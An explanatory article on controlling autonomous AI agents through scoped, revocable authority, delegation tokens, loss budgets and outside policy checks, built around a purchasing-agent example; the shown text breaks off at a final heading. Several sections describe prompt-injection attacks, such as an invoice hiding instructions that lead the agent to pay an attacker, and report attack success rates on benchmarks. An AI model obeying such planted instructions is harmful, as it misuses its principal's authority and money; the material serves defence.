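# Limiting the authority of autonomous AI systems, recording their decisions and making them fail safely

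## What authority an AI system has, and how limits, records and safe failure work together

An autonomous AI system carries out actions towards a goal without a person confirming each one. Such systems now pay suppliers, change records, run code and drive cars. Their operators rely on three kinds of control to contain the damage when a system errs or an attacker takes it over. Limits restrict what the system may do. Records store what it did, on what information and with whose permission, so that people can detect and trace faults. Safe-failure designs bring the system to an acceptable condition when something goes wrong, for instance by halting it or handing its work to a person. All three are older than modern AI. The new difficulty is that a statistical model selects the actions, and its developers cannot list them in advance.

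### What an agent is

The common name for such a system is an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a textbook definition, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gave a narrower description in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it wrote in 2026 with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. There, an agent is a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) that is connected to outside tools, data sources, memory and a planning process, and that works towards goals nobody has fully specified. In what follows, an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, in software or through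 a machine. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

A company might use an agent to buy supplies. When stock runs low, the agent compares offers, picks a supplier and pays. To pay, the LLM inside the agent produces a tool call, which is a request for outside software to read or change something. Here that software is the payment system, which moves the money because the LLM cannot. Before the payment system acts on the request, other software can run a policy check, a test outside the model that allows, refuses or holds the action.

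A driverless taxi is an agent too. It senses the street through cameras and other instruments and acts through steering and brakes, and its principal is the company that runs the service. Its decisions take effect within a fraction of a second, so nobody has time to approve a lane change, and the company cannot reverse a collision as it might recover a payment. Limits on a taxi therefore tend to concern where, when and how fast it may drive.

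### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do. Authority is the set of actions its principal permits. The scope of that authority is its written limits (which actions, on what, up to what amount, until when). Autonomy is how far the agent runs without a person taking part.

Companies already distinguish capability from permission for their human staff. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, point out that an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, says that letting a robot work unsupervised in a warehouse does not permit the same robot to work unsupervised in a care home. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car certified for highways. The same car may well be able to drive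 on other roads.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability, because developers usually give better models more of it. Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is still the developer's choice. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build five different products, distinguished by the user's role. For the purchasing agent, the roles would be roughly as follows. As an operator, a buyer on the company's staff decides what to order, and the agent fills in forms on request. As a collaborator, the buyer shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. As a consultant, the buyer comments on the agent's plan but no longer edits its work directly. As an approver, the buyer hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a signature, such as for a large payment. As an observer, the buyer can only read the activity log and press an emergency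 off-switch.

The same essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, which is roughly what an agent's tools allow it to affect. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised and do little harm. A designer can therefore adjust autonomy and agency separately.

Some usage data fit the claim that autonomy is a choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post that reproduces the findings, the longest-running sessions went from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45 within three months. The increase was smooth across model releases. If capability alone drove it, session length would probably have risen in jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers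 that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The evidence is only suggestive, because it covers the longest sessions with one company's product, and users may have brought longer tasks.

The separation is also less clean than the slogan. Zheng and colleagues let capability set a ceiling, so that an agent which cannot plan several steps ahead never qualifies for open-ended work, whatever its owner would like. An approver-level agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need a signature, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the essay by Feng and colleagues, lists this there as an open question. Recognising them is a skill, and a design that depends on it inherits the model's errors. (The Australian Cyber Security Centre's answer is that designers or operators should fix the approval points and never leave them to the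 agent.)

Measuring autonomy runs into the same problem. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user, and assigning it the level at which it first passes. This measures the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on how capable it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. The distinction works well as a description of design but cannot yet be measured well from outside.

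An AI system's authority can vary separately from its autonomy. A company could let its agent order anything from anyone but require a buyer to confirm each order, which would give the agent wide authority and little autonomy. It could also let the agent reorder printer paper for up to $50 without asking anybody, which would give it narrow authority but more autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction in its definitions, with one set of rules for which actions an agent may take part in and another for how independently those actions may proceed.

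Autonomy level numbers now appear in product documents and policies, but they convey little unless the scale is named, because scales define them differently. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, level A3 means that the agent executes consequential actions by itself within bounded authority. In the ExxonMobil framework, A3 means that the agent acts under supervision, with human approval, a means of reversal or some other mitigation for each action. The purchasing agent, which pays without asking for approval, is an A3 on the first scale and closer to an A4 on the second. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses the scale of Feng and colleagues and includes systems at level 2, the collaborator, or above.

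### Three principles from 1975

Computer scientists faced the problem of restricting authority when many people began to share one machine. Half a century ago Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, three of which underlie nearly everything that engineers now propose for agents. (Two of their terms have shifted since. Their "principal" is whatever entity receives an authorisation, and their "capability" is an unforgeable ticket granting access.)

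Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident. It also makes misuse of a privilege quicker to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. The reason is that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful permissions. If a purchasing agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list and someone forgets to add a legitimate one, the payment fails and the supplier complains within days. If the agent may pay anyone except known fraudsters and someone forgets to add a fraudster, nobody complains. A control fails closed if it refuses or halts when it is broken or unsure, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. Which of these is safe depends on the harm in question.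 A door lock that failed closed in both directions, for example, would be deadly in a fire. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the same fault in AI agents, where an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" if the software checks permissions only at start-up.

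The centre's guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that breaks all three rules. It gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the day of deployment. Other agents come to trust the agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

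Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a breach could substitute for preventing it, because a clever attacker who gets in can also erase the traces. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who finds a violation should examine that part of the system more closely.

### The purchasing agent's accounts

The company's agent makes 40 payments on a normal day, averaging $100 each and totaling about $4,000. The payment system accepts up to 20 payments an hour from it, each of at most $500. An attacker hides instructions in a supplier's invoice, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent starts paying the attacker's account. The $500 cap blocks a single payment of $10,000, but the agent can still send the attacker that amount within an hour through 20 payments of $500.

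How bad can this get? The following accounting is this text's own simplification and not a published model:

loss ≤ rate × largest loss per action × (time to notice + time to stop) + harm done by stopping

Suppose staff take 6 hours to notice and another half hour to shut the agent off. Leaving aside the harm done by stopping, the bound is 20 payments an hour × $500 × 6.5 hours = $65,000. This amounts to 130 payments, all within the rules, and exceeds two weeks of ordinary spending.

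The company then adds a rolling 24-hour budget of $5,000. Before each payment, a policy check adds up the payments from the past 24 hours and refuses the new one if it would push the total over the budget. The attacker can now make at most ten payments, which takes about half an hour at full speed, and the loss over those 6.5 hours cannot exceed $5,000. It would often be lower, because legitimate payments count toward the same budget.

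| Term in the formula | Starting value | Control that acts on it | Bound after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 20 an hour | Limit on payments per hour | $16,250 at 5 an hour |
| Largest loss per action | $500 | Cap per payment | $32,500 at $250 |
| Time to notice | 6 hours | Records, and someone or something reading them | $15,000 at 1 hour |
| Time to stop | 30 minutes | A tested way to halt the agent | $61,000 at 6 minutes |
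| Harm done by stopping | Left out above | A safe state to stop in, such as a buyer taking over urgent orders | Added on top |
| The whole product | $65,000 | Rolling budget | $5,000 |

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. One is easy to find for the purchasing agent, which can stop paying and let some orders arrive late. Stopping it faster would gain little, because noticing a problem takes twelve times as long as stopping the agent. For the taxi, noticing and stopping take seconds, a single action may kill someone, and stopping can also do great harm, because a car that halts in moving traffic is a hazard.

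At these numbers the budget seems well worth having, but it leaves gaps and can block legitimate orders. It renews every day, so a theft that nobody notices for three days can reach $15,000, which is why a company with a good budget still needs records. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a test with agents that trade on a blockchain. In one attack, each trade lost about 1.8% of its value, which the policy for single transactions allowed, so no check on one transaction could catch it. A budget on the cumulative loss per session held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 in the nine variants where trades went through, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. However, an attacker who comes back in a new session gets a new allowance. The budget also rejected 9 of 200 transactions in a test of ordinary activity. The purchasing agent has $1,000 of slack on an average day,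 so a day 25% busier than usual would use it up, and further legitimate orders would be rejected.

How often the check runs also matters. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) derives a bound for a related budget, which counts an agent's unauthorised actions. The bound includes an allowance for what the agent does between the last test and the halt, and testing after every tool call shrinks that allowance. If the company summed its payments only once an hour, a total just under $5,000 would pass, and the agent could then make 20 more payments of $500 before the next check. The loss could come close to $15,000, about $10,000 more than with complete mediation, which checks every payment.

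### Harms outside the formula

The formula needs a price for the worst single action, and some actions can't be priced. If the purchasing agent can also edit contracts, as in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenario, one edit that moves no money could bind the company for years. A leaked personnel file costs nothing on the day it leaks. *ARC* mentions a robot that can administer medication, and a cap in dollars would not limit the harm from a wrong dose. For harms like these, the first control to use is scope, which means leaving the action out of the agent's authority or having a person approve each instance.

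The formula also covers only one agent at a time. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a firm with fifty procurement agents, each handling one product line and able to place orders of up to $50,000. The firm tolerates $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a trading day. Normally the agents buy at different times and stay well below that limit. When one trigger reaches all of them, each proposes a purchase within its own limits, and checks on individual actions let the firm overdraw its limit by a factor of 2.4. The paper proposes a single ledger shared by all the agents. Before any order goes out, trusted software estimates how much of it the firm could not recover, charges that amount to the ledger and refuses any order that would break the firm's limit. The estimate has to come from that software because a compromised tool could misstate an order's type or split a large order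 into many small ones.

Ten purchasing agents with a $5,000 budget each can together spend up to $50,000, and if all ten read the same poisoned price list, they may well spend it all on the same afternoon. A shared ledger could enforce one limit on their total spending, but every agent would then depend on it, and an error in it would affect them all. Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles include keeping such shared mechanisms to a minimum.

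## Granting limited authority that can be withdrawn

A $500 cap on the purchasing agent's payments works only if the payment system can identify which requests come from the agent. If the company gave the agent the login of its purchasing manager, who may approve payments of up to $10,000, the system would apply the manager's limit to the agent. The manager would have to change her own password to shut the agent out, and nobody could tell afterwards which of the two had paid a bill. The company avoids these problems by giving the agent its own identity and granting it part of the manager's authority for a limited time, in a form the payment system can verify.

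*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, which confirms who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that party may do. A shared password removes this distinction, because anyone who logs in as the manager can do everything the manager can.

### A grant from start to finish

Many online services already delegate authority through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in to an authorisation server that the airline trusts, sees what access the calendar has requested and agrees. The server then issues an access token, which the calendar presents to the airline with each request. The token has a scope,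 such as reading itineraries, and usually an expiry time. With this token, the calendar cannot book a flight, but it can keep reading itineraries while the traveller is offline.

An access token does not have to identify the traveller. An extension called OpenID Connect adds an ID token, which contains information about the person who logged in. Both kinds of token are often JSON Web Tokens, which the server signs cryptographically so that the airline can detect a forged or altered one without contacting the server.

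For the purchasing agent, a grant could run as follows.

1. The manager logs in to the company's authorisation server, which confirms her identity and looks up her $10,000 limit.
2. The server registers the agent under its own identifier, with a cryptographic key that the software around the LLM uses to prove that identity.
3. The manager approves a grant, and the server issues a token for payments of at most $500 each, at this payment system only, for 15 minutes.
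4. The agent's software attaches the token to each payment request. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and the scope, and refuses the payment if any check fails.
5. The token expires. While the grant stands, the agent's software can fetch a new token without troubling the manager. Once she withdraws the grant, the server issues no more.

The $500 limit in step 3 is more precise than many real scopes. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the industry's standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other provide only coarse scopes. If the token permits just "payments", the payment system has to store the $500 limit itself.

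Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so the LLM should not have access to the token. An LLM with a token in its working text may reveal it to an attacker who uses the right prompt. South and colleagues raise the same concern about card numbers that users paste into a prompt. MiniScope, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, leaves the reusable credentials with an intermediary that makes requests for the agent. Token theft is also an old problem outside AI, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, finalised general guidelines on it in September.

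### Naming the agent as well as the person

OAuth handles step 4 well within one company. A supplier or bank outside it would want to know more, such as whether it is dealing with software and whom that software acts for. South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token for the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, which contains the scope of the permission, references to the other two tokens, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and optionally an address where services can log what the agent does. A service that trusts the identity provider can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person and that this person granted the permission it is using.

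A description of an agent's limitations can matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's diagnostic agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as able to do whatever the physician can and sends it a record that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent diagnoses from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. A token stating that the agent reads only text would have let the portal request a human review of the video.

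South and colleagues propose that the manager describe the scope in plain language, an LLM turn the description into formal rules, and the manager correct and approve the rules before conventional software enforces them. They recommend that the rules restrict resources (which accounts, folders or databases) more than tasks, because resources are easier to list. The translation is a weak point because a reviewer can miss a subtle error in a long policy, and an attacker could try to inject instructions into the translation. South and colleagues leave testing its robustness to future work.

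Their design also has drawbacks in everyday use. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can see which services every agent visits. The paper also discusses verifiable credentials, which let an agent show only the facts a service needs without going through a single provider. But developers would have to rebuild the renewal and revocation mechanisms that OpenID Connect already has.

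### Passing authority to a sub-agent

The purchasing agent might leave price comparison to a sub-agent. If it passes on its own token, the sub-agent can make payments too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which each action has a genuine credential but is no longer tied to what the person authorised. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a user whose token covers both projects and personnel matters, so agents that handle only projects inherit access to personnel files.

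One remedy is token exchange, an OAuth extension in which the purchasing agent sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the sub-agent. The new token can name both the person whose authority it carries and the agent using it. Every handover goes through the server, which can refuse it, but the agent has to be able to reach the server each time.

How much should each party in the chain receive? *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the rule as a formula:

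S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the party at step i of the chain, S(pᵢ) is its effective scope, and S_role(pᵢ) is the scope its own role allows. The symbol ⊓ stands for whatever both scopes permit, which is the intersection for lists of actions and the smaller number for spending limits. Each further step either keeps the scope the same or shrinks it.

| Party | Scope of its own role | Effective scope |
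|---|---|---|
| Manager | Read prices, pay up to $10,000 | Read prices, pay up to $10,000 |
| Purchasing agent | Read prices, pay up to $500 | Read prices, pay up to $500 |
| Price-comparison sub-agent | Read prices | Read prices |
| The same sub-agent, set up wrongly | Read prices, pay up to $2,000 | Read prices, pay up to $500 |

In the last row, the rule keeps the misconfigured sub-agent from exceeding $500, but the sub-agent can still pay, which it should never have been able to do. Under the same rule, if the company cuts the manager's limit to $300, the agent's effective limit should also fall to $300, provided that something recalculates it.

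In *Bounded Agents*, the surrounding infrastructure calculates an agent's scope, because an agent that set its own could set it wrongly. It also tracks six limits for the session, including the length of the delegation chain and the number of irreversible effects, and these too can only decrease along the chain. *AgentCap* (2026) adds rules on which types of agent may delegate to which, and treats a request for wider authority as malformed.

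Intersection has two weaknesses. First, it needs an agreed order of scopes, which is obvious for dollar amounts but less obvious for scopes described in words. Whether "edit proposals" is narrower than "edit project documents" depends on how the company files its proposals. Second, intersection limits each chain separately, so capping the combined spending of several sub-agents still requires a shared ledger. Even that ledger can allow overspending if it checks two payments at the same time against the same balance. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time.

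### Restrictions in the token or in a central register

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow without asking a server. They rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Suppose the payment system has a secret key K and issues a token with the identifier "id". Its first code is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

where HMAC is the keyed hash. To add the restriction c₁, "at most $500", the manager's software computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives the agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, and keeps s₀ to itself. The agent can add c₂, "read only", in the same way and pass the result to the sub-agent. The sub-agent cannot strip out c₂, because it would need s₁ to do so, and it never received s₁. When a request arrives, the payment system recomputes the codes from K and accepts the request only if the last code matches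 and every restriction holds. Since a request has to satisfy all the restrictions at once, the intersection comes for free.

The restrictions work only if the system that checks them can interpret them, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out. A payment system that cannot interpret "office supplies only" has to either refuse the payment or ignore the restriction, and ignoring it would mean failing open. A macaroon can carry the text "at most $5,000 in 24 hours", but other software has to add up the payments. The hash also doesn't correct a badly chosen starting scope. *CAPMAS* combines macaroons with a model that picks the scope by matching it to the meaning of the task, and if the model picks too broad a scope, the cryptography will protect that overly broad limit.

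Alternatively, the payment system can look up the agent's current authority in a central register. Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose such a register for companies in *Overlaying Governance*. They object that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. Their register is a graph, a network of recorded relations such as "the manager delegates to the purchasing agent" and "this agent has an active session in the purchasing department". A relation can carry a condition, such as expiring after an hour.

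The software lets an agent read a document only if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to, and an unbroken chain of delegations connects the agent to a person who may read the document. If a manager deletes her delegation to the agent, the chain breaks and the agent's next request fails, as do requests from sub-agents further down the chain. However, the agent keeps its access if another manager has also delegated to it, so in an emergency the organisation would have to break every chain or end the agent's sessions.

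Ibrahim and Li measured the delay on simulated workplaces modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but some took much longer, and in the largest cases the mean check time rose to about 2.2 times that of the same system without agents. The benchmark used synthetic data and measured speed, not resistance to attack. Their proof that agents cannot exceed the authority behind them covers only accesses that go through the register, so it does not apply if an agent can reach the files another way.

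For a purchasing agent that makes at most 20 payments an hour, 7 milliseconds per payment is negligible. A live register therefore seems better for payments inside one company, although every payment then depends on it. If the register breaks down, the payment system has to fail closed, which makes orders late. The case for tokens is stronger between companies, because Ibrahim and Li assume a single trusted domain and an outside supplier would probably have no access to the register.

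*AgentCap* combines signed tokens with a check of the whole delegation chain at each request, from the last delegate back to the original grant. At every link, it checks that the signature is valid, that the token narrows the authority passed to it, and that no one has revoked the token. It never relies on an earlier validation of the chain. *InterSAGE* (2026) tests each narrowing of authority with only a set intersection and a signature check, so the verifier doesn't have to interpret a policy language at every link.

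### What slow revocation costs

Suppose the manager discovers the theft and withdraws the agent's grant just after the server has issued a new 15-minute token. If the payment system checks only the token's signature, expiry and scope, it will accept the token until it expires. At 20 payments an hour, the attacker can make 5 more payments, worth $2,500. If the manager acts at a random moment in the token's life, the average loss after withdrawal is $1,250.

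| How long a token lasts | Further payments, at worst | Further loss, at worst | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | $10,000 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | $2,500 | 96 |
| 3 minutes | 1 | $500 | 480 |
| Payment system looks up each payment | 0 | $0 | None needed for revocation |

These figures leave out the rolling budget of $5,000, which would halve the loss in the first row. They also assume that payments are evenly spaced. A payment system that limits payments to 20 per hour but allows bursts could accept all 20 before a single 3-minute token expires.

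Shortening the token's life reduces the loss but sends more requests to the authorisation server. An agent that renews a 15-minute token around the clock contacts the server 96 times a day, whereas checking each payment on a normal day takes 40 lookups. Short-lived tokens make more sense for an agent that reads thousands of prices an hour, because checking each read would require thousands of lookups, and a few more minutes of reading after its authority is withdrawn would do little harm.

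Revocation delay would add little to this company's losses. If the company had set no budget, the attacker could already have taken $65,000, and the leftover token would add less than 4% to that. The delay would matter more to a company that detects theft within minutes.

Withdrawing a token also does not stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang list several problems that can remain: a sub-agent that carries on after its parent has changed the plan, a stored copy of data that the agent may no longer read, and a retry of an operation whose outcome nobody knows. If the payment system checks a payment when the agent submits it but sends the money overnight, the company needs a second check when the money is sent.

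### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them.

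Instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice can trick the purchasing agent into misusing its authority. The attacker has no right to move the company's money, but the agent does, and its token passes every check because the signature is genuine, the token has not expired and each payment is within the $500 limit. Restricting payments to approved suppliers would stop transfers to an unknown account, but not payment of inflated bills from an approved supplier.

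Intersecting the agent's permissions with the requester's helps when the company can identify the requester. Suppose an intern with no purchasing authority asks an agent that may spend $400 to order a $400 chair. With a single standing token, the agent could make the payment. The server can prevent this by issuing a separate token for each job that permits only what both the requester and the agent may do.

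Ibrahim and Li's theorem guarantees only that every access by an agent traces back to some authorised person, who need not be the person whose request the agent is handling. If the manager and the intern both delegate to the same agent, it can use the manager's authority while working for the intern without violating the theorem. Giving each user a separate agent identity would probably close this gap, but it would create many more identities to manage.

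The invoice is harder to guard against, because the attacker never appears as a requester. The malicious text arrives as data during a job that the manager did authorise, and both she and the agent are allowed to make payments. Ibrahim and Li propose separating reading from acting. In their example, a sub-agent that may only read opens a design document containing an instruction to push code to the live product. It has no access to the code repository, so it cannot comply. But the sub-agent reports to a planning agent, which may delegate repository access to a third agent, and a poisoned summary could lead the planner to do so. Such a design therefore has to enforce Zhou and Zhang's principle that information an agent finds along the way may inform its decisions but cannot grant it authority. The token cannot enforce this alone, so individual actions must also be checked.

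### Least privilege when nobody knows the actions in advance

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) used a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), to ask the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The NCCoE also asked whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, how it can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. It also asked about agents that combine data from sources a user could see separately, because the combined answer may be more sensitive than any single source. The project concentrates on agents within companies and agencies and sets aside external agents from untrusted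 sources.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In a post based partly on those comments, NIST then described many of the weaknesses as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten tenets. In Biometric Update's summary, they treat each agent as an accountable identity traceable to whoever launched it, and call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. According to the same summary, stopping a confused deputy takes several of the tenets together.

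NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and in mid-November the page for the NCCoE project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invited comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI".) As summarised, the tenets restate the goal of minimal access more than they explain how to set it, the question raised in February.

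As a partial answer, South and colleagues recommend fixing the resources an agent may use and leaving its steps open. The company cannot predict which web pages its agent will consult about printer paper, but it can predict which account the agent will pay from. It could therefore let the agent read widely but pay only from that account. Reading is still risky, because an agent that can open confidential contracts and search the web may leak the contracts' contents in its search terms. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document does not include permission to send it anywhere.

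Another option is to set permissions after the agent has proposed a plan. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the proposed plan, and Progent, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, requires approval before an agent's permissions can expand. The privilege an agent needs then depends on the plan it picks. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, but using the service requires permission to disclose the records to another company. Granting whatever the proposed plan requires therefore doesn't guarantee least privilege, because a different plan might do the same task with fewer permissions. If the plan changes often, the manager also gets many approval requests, and South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many start granting them without checking them properly.

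### When the company is bound anyway

Technical scope limits what the agent can make other software do, but a court may find that the company's obligations go beyond that scope. In agency law, actual authority is what the principal has granted, while apparent authority is what a reasonable outsider would believe the agent has, based on how the principal has presented the agent. An agent can bind its principal through either.

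Suppose the company has told a supplier that its AI agent handles orders. The agent emails the supplier to accept a quote for $8,000. The $500 limit doesn't prevent this, because the email doesn't go through the payment system. When the invoice arrives, the payment system blocks the payment, but the supplier may have a claim to the money if it reasonably believed that the agent had authority to place the order. An agent that can send email may therefore be able to make contracts, and a careful scope has to cover both.

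South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would make suppliers less reliant on whether an agent appears authorised, because they could confirm its authority automatically. A supplier shown a $500 limit would probably struggle to argue that an $8,000 order looked authorised. This protection depends on the supplier receiving the limit in a form it can use, since outsiders cannot see a restriction that exists only in the company's own payment system.

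South and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far courts will apply these doctrines to software, because the doctrines rest on notions such as intent and consent. They cite a dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its website. The ruling supports the general point that companies are responsible for their systems, but it does not settle the question of the $8,000 order, because it concerned wrong information and not an agent's power to make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, recognises that automated processes can form agreements. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them fails to follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have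 caught.

Revoking an agent's authority involves a legal delay as well as a technical one. Under the common law of agency, ending an agent's actual authority does not automatically end its apparent authority, which can last as long as outsiders reasonably believe the agent is still authorized. The manager can delete the agent's grant and stop its payments within seconds, but suppliers who have dealt with the agent for a year will not know that unless the company tells them.

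## Checking each action before it takes effect

A valid token proves that the purchasing agent may make payments, but it doesn't show whether the company should make the payment the agent is proposing. The policy check assesses that from the payment's amount and recipient and what the agent has already spent.

### One payment through the check

Suppose the agent proposes to pay $480 to a paper supplier. The software around the LLM first puts the request into a standard form, because payment tools may differ in whether they count in cents or call the recipient a payee. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) uses five fields for this: the operation, the resource it affects, its parameters, a risk category and the context.

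Next, the software looks up facts that the rules need but the request doesn't include, such as the $3,900 the agent has paid out over the past 24 hours. These facts have to come from the company's own records, since a hijacked agent could report a lower total. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) take the agent's identity from the authenticated connection, because an agent that could put any name in its request could choose whose limits apply to it.

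A program then evaluates the rules. Companies can write these in a policy language, which is more restricted than an ordinary programming language and so easier to read and analyse. In Cedar, one such language, the agent's cap and budget could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Account::"office-supplies"
) when {
  context.amount <= 500 &&
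  context.paidLast24h + context.amount <= 5000
};
```

The top half names the agent, the action and the account. Both conditions below it hold, since $480 is under the cap and the total, $3,900 + $480 = $4,380, is within the budget. Cedar therefore allows the payment. It refuses any request that no rule permits.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so to hold a payment, the company could write two rules, a strict one for payments that go straight through and a looser one for payments that a buyer has approved. If the supplier changed its bank account last week, the payment would fail the strict rule. If it still passed the looser one, the software would hold it and notify a buyer.

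Finally, the payment system sends the money. To stop two simultaneous payments from both using the last $500 of the budget, *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) checks each request and reserves the amount it needs in one indivisible step. A successful action uses up the reservation, and a verified failure releases it. If nobody knows whether the action went through, the reservation stays in place until someone finds out.

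### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The company could instead write "never pay more than $500" in the agent's instructions. The LLM would read that instruction along with the invoice, and a cleverly worded invoice could lead it to disregard the limit. If the instruction were the only limit, the payment system would carry out the LLM's request to pay $5,000.

Li and colleagues tested such wording on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks with simulated tools while an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. With Qwen3-max and no defence, 21.2% of attacks succeeded. Repeating the user's request to the model lowered this to 9.6%, and marking outside text as untrusted lowered it to 11.2%. Neither helped much on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks unfold over many steps, where repeating the request lowered the success rate only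 from 76.3% to 72.1%.

Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions, and training seems to help more. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. But training relies on learned behaviour and gives no hard guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* An outside policy check such as `amount <= 500` gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is. Training and policy checks work well together, and adding an outside check to Claude Sonnet 4 cut successful attacks to 0.5%.

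The check should also run outside the agent's own software. Oswal and Cadeddu describe checks inside the agent's process as the most common approach and structurally the weakest, because one failure can disable both the agent and the check, and the same team edits both under the same deadlines. Network controls can allow or block the agent's access to the payment system, but they cannot distinguish a $50 payment from a $5,000 one.

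Like the central register, an outside check covers only the requests that pass through it, so the cap wouldn't apply to anything the agent bought in a browser with a stored company card. A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu ran a component meant to verify their records, but for fifty days it reported that it was ready while verifying nothing. The company could guard against this by submitting a test payment of $501 every day and raising an alarm if it goes through.

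### Fixed lists and budgets

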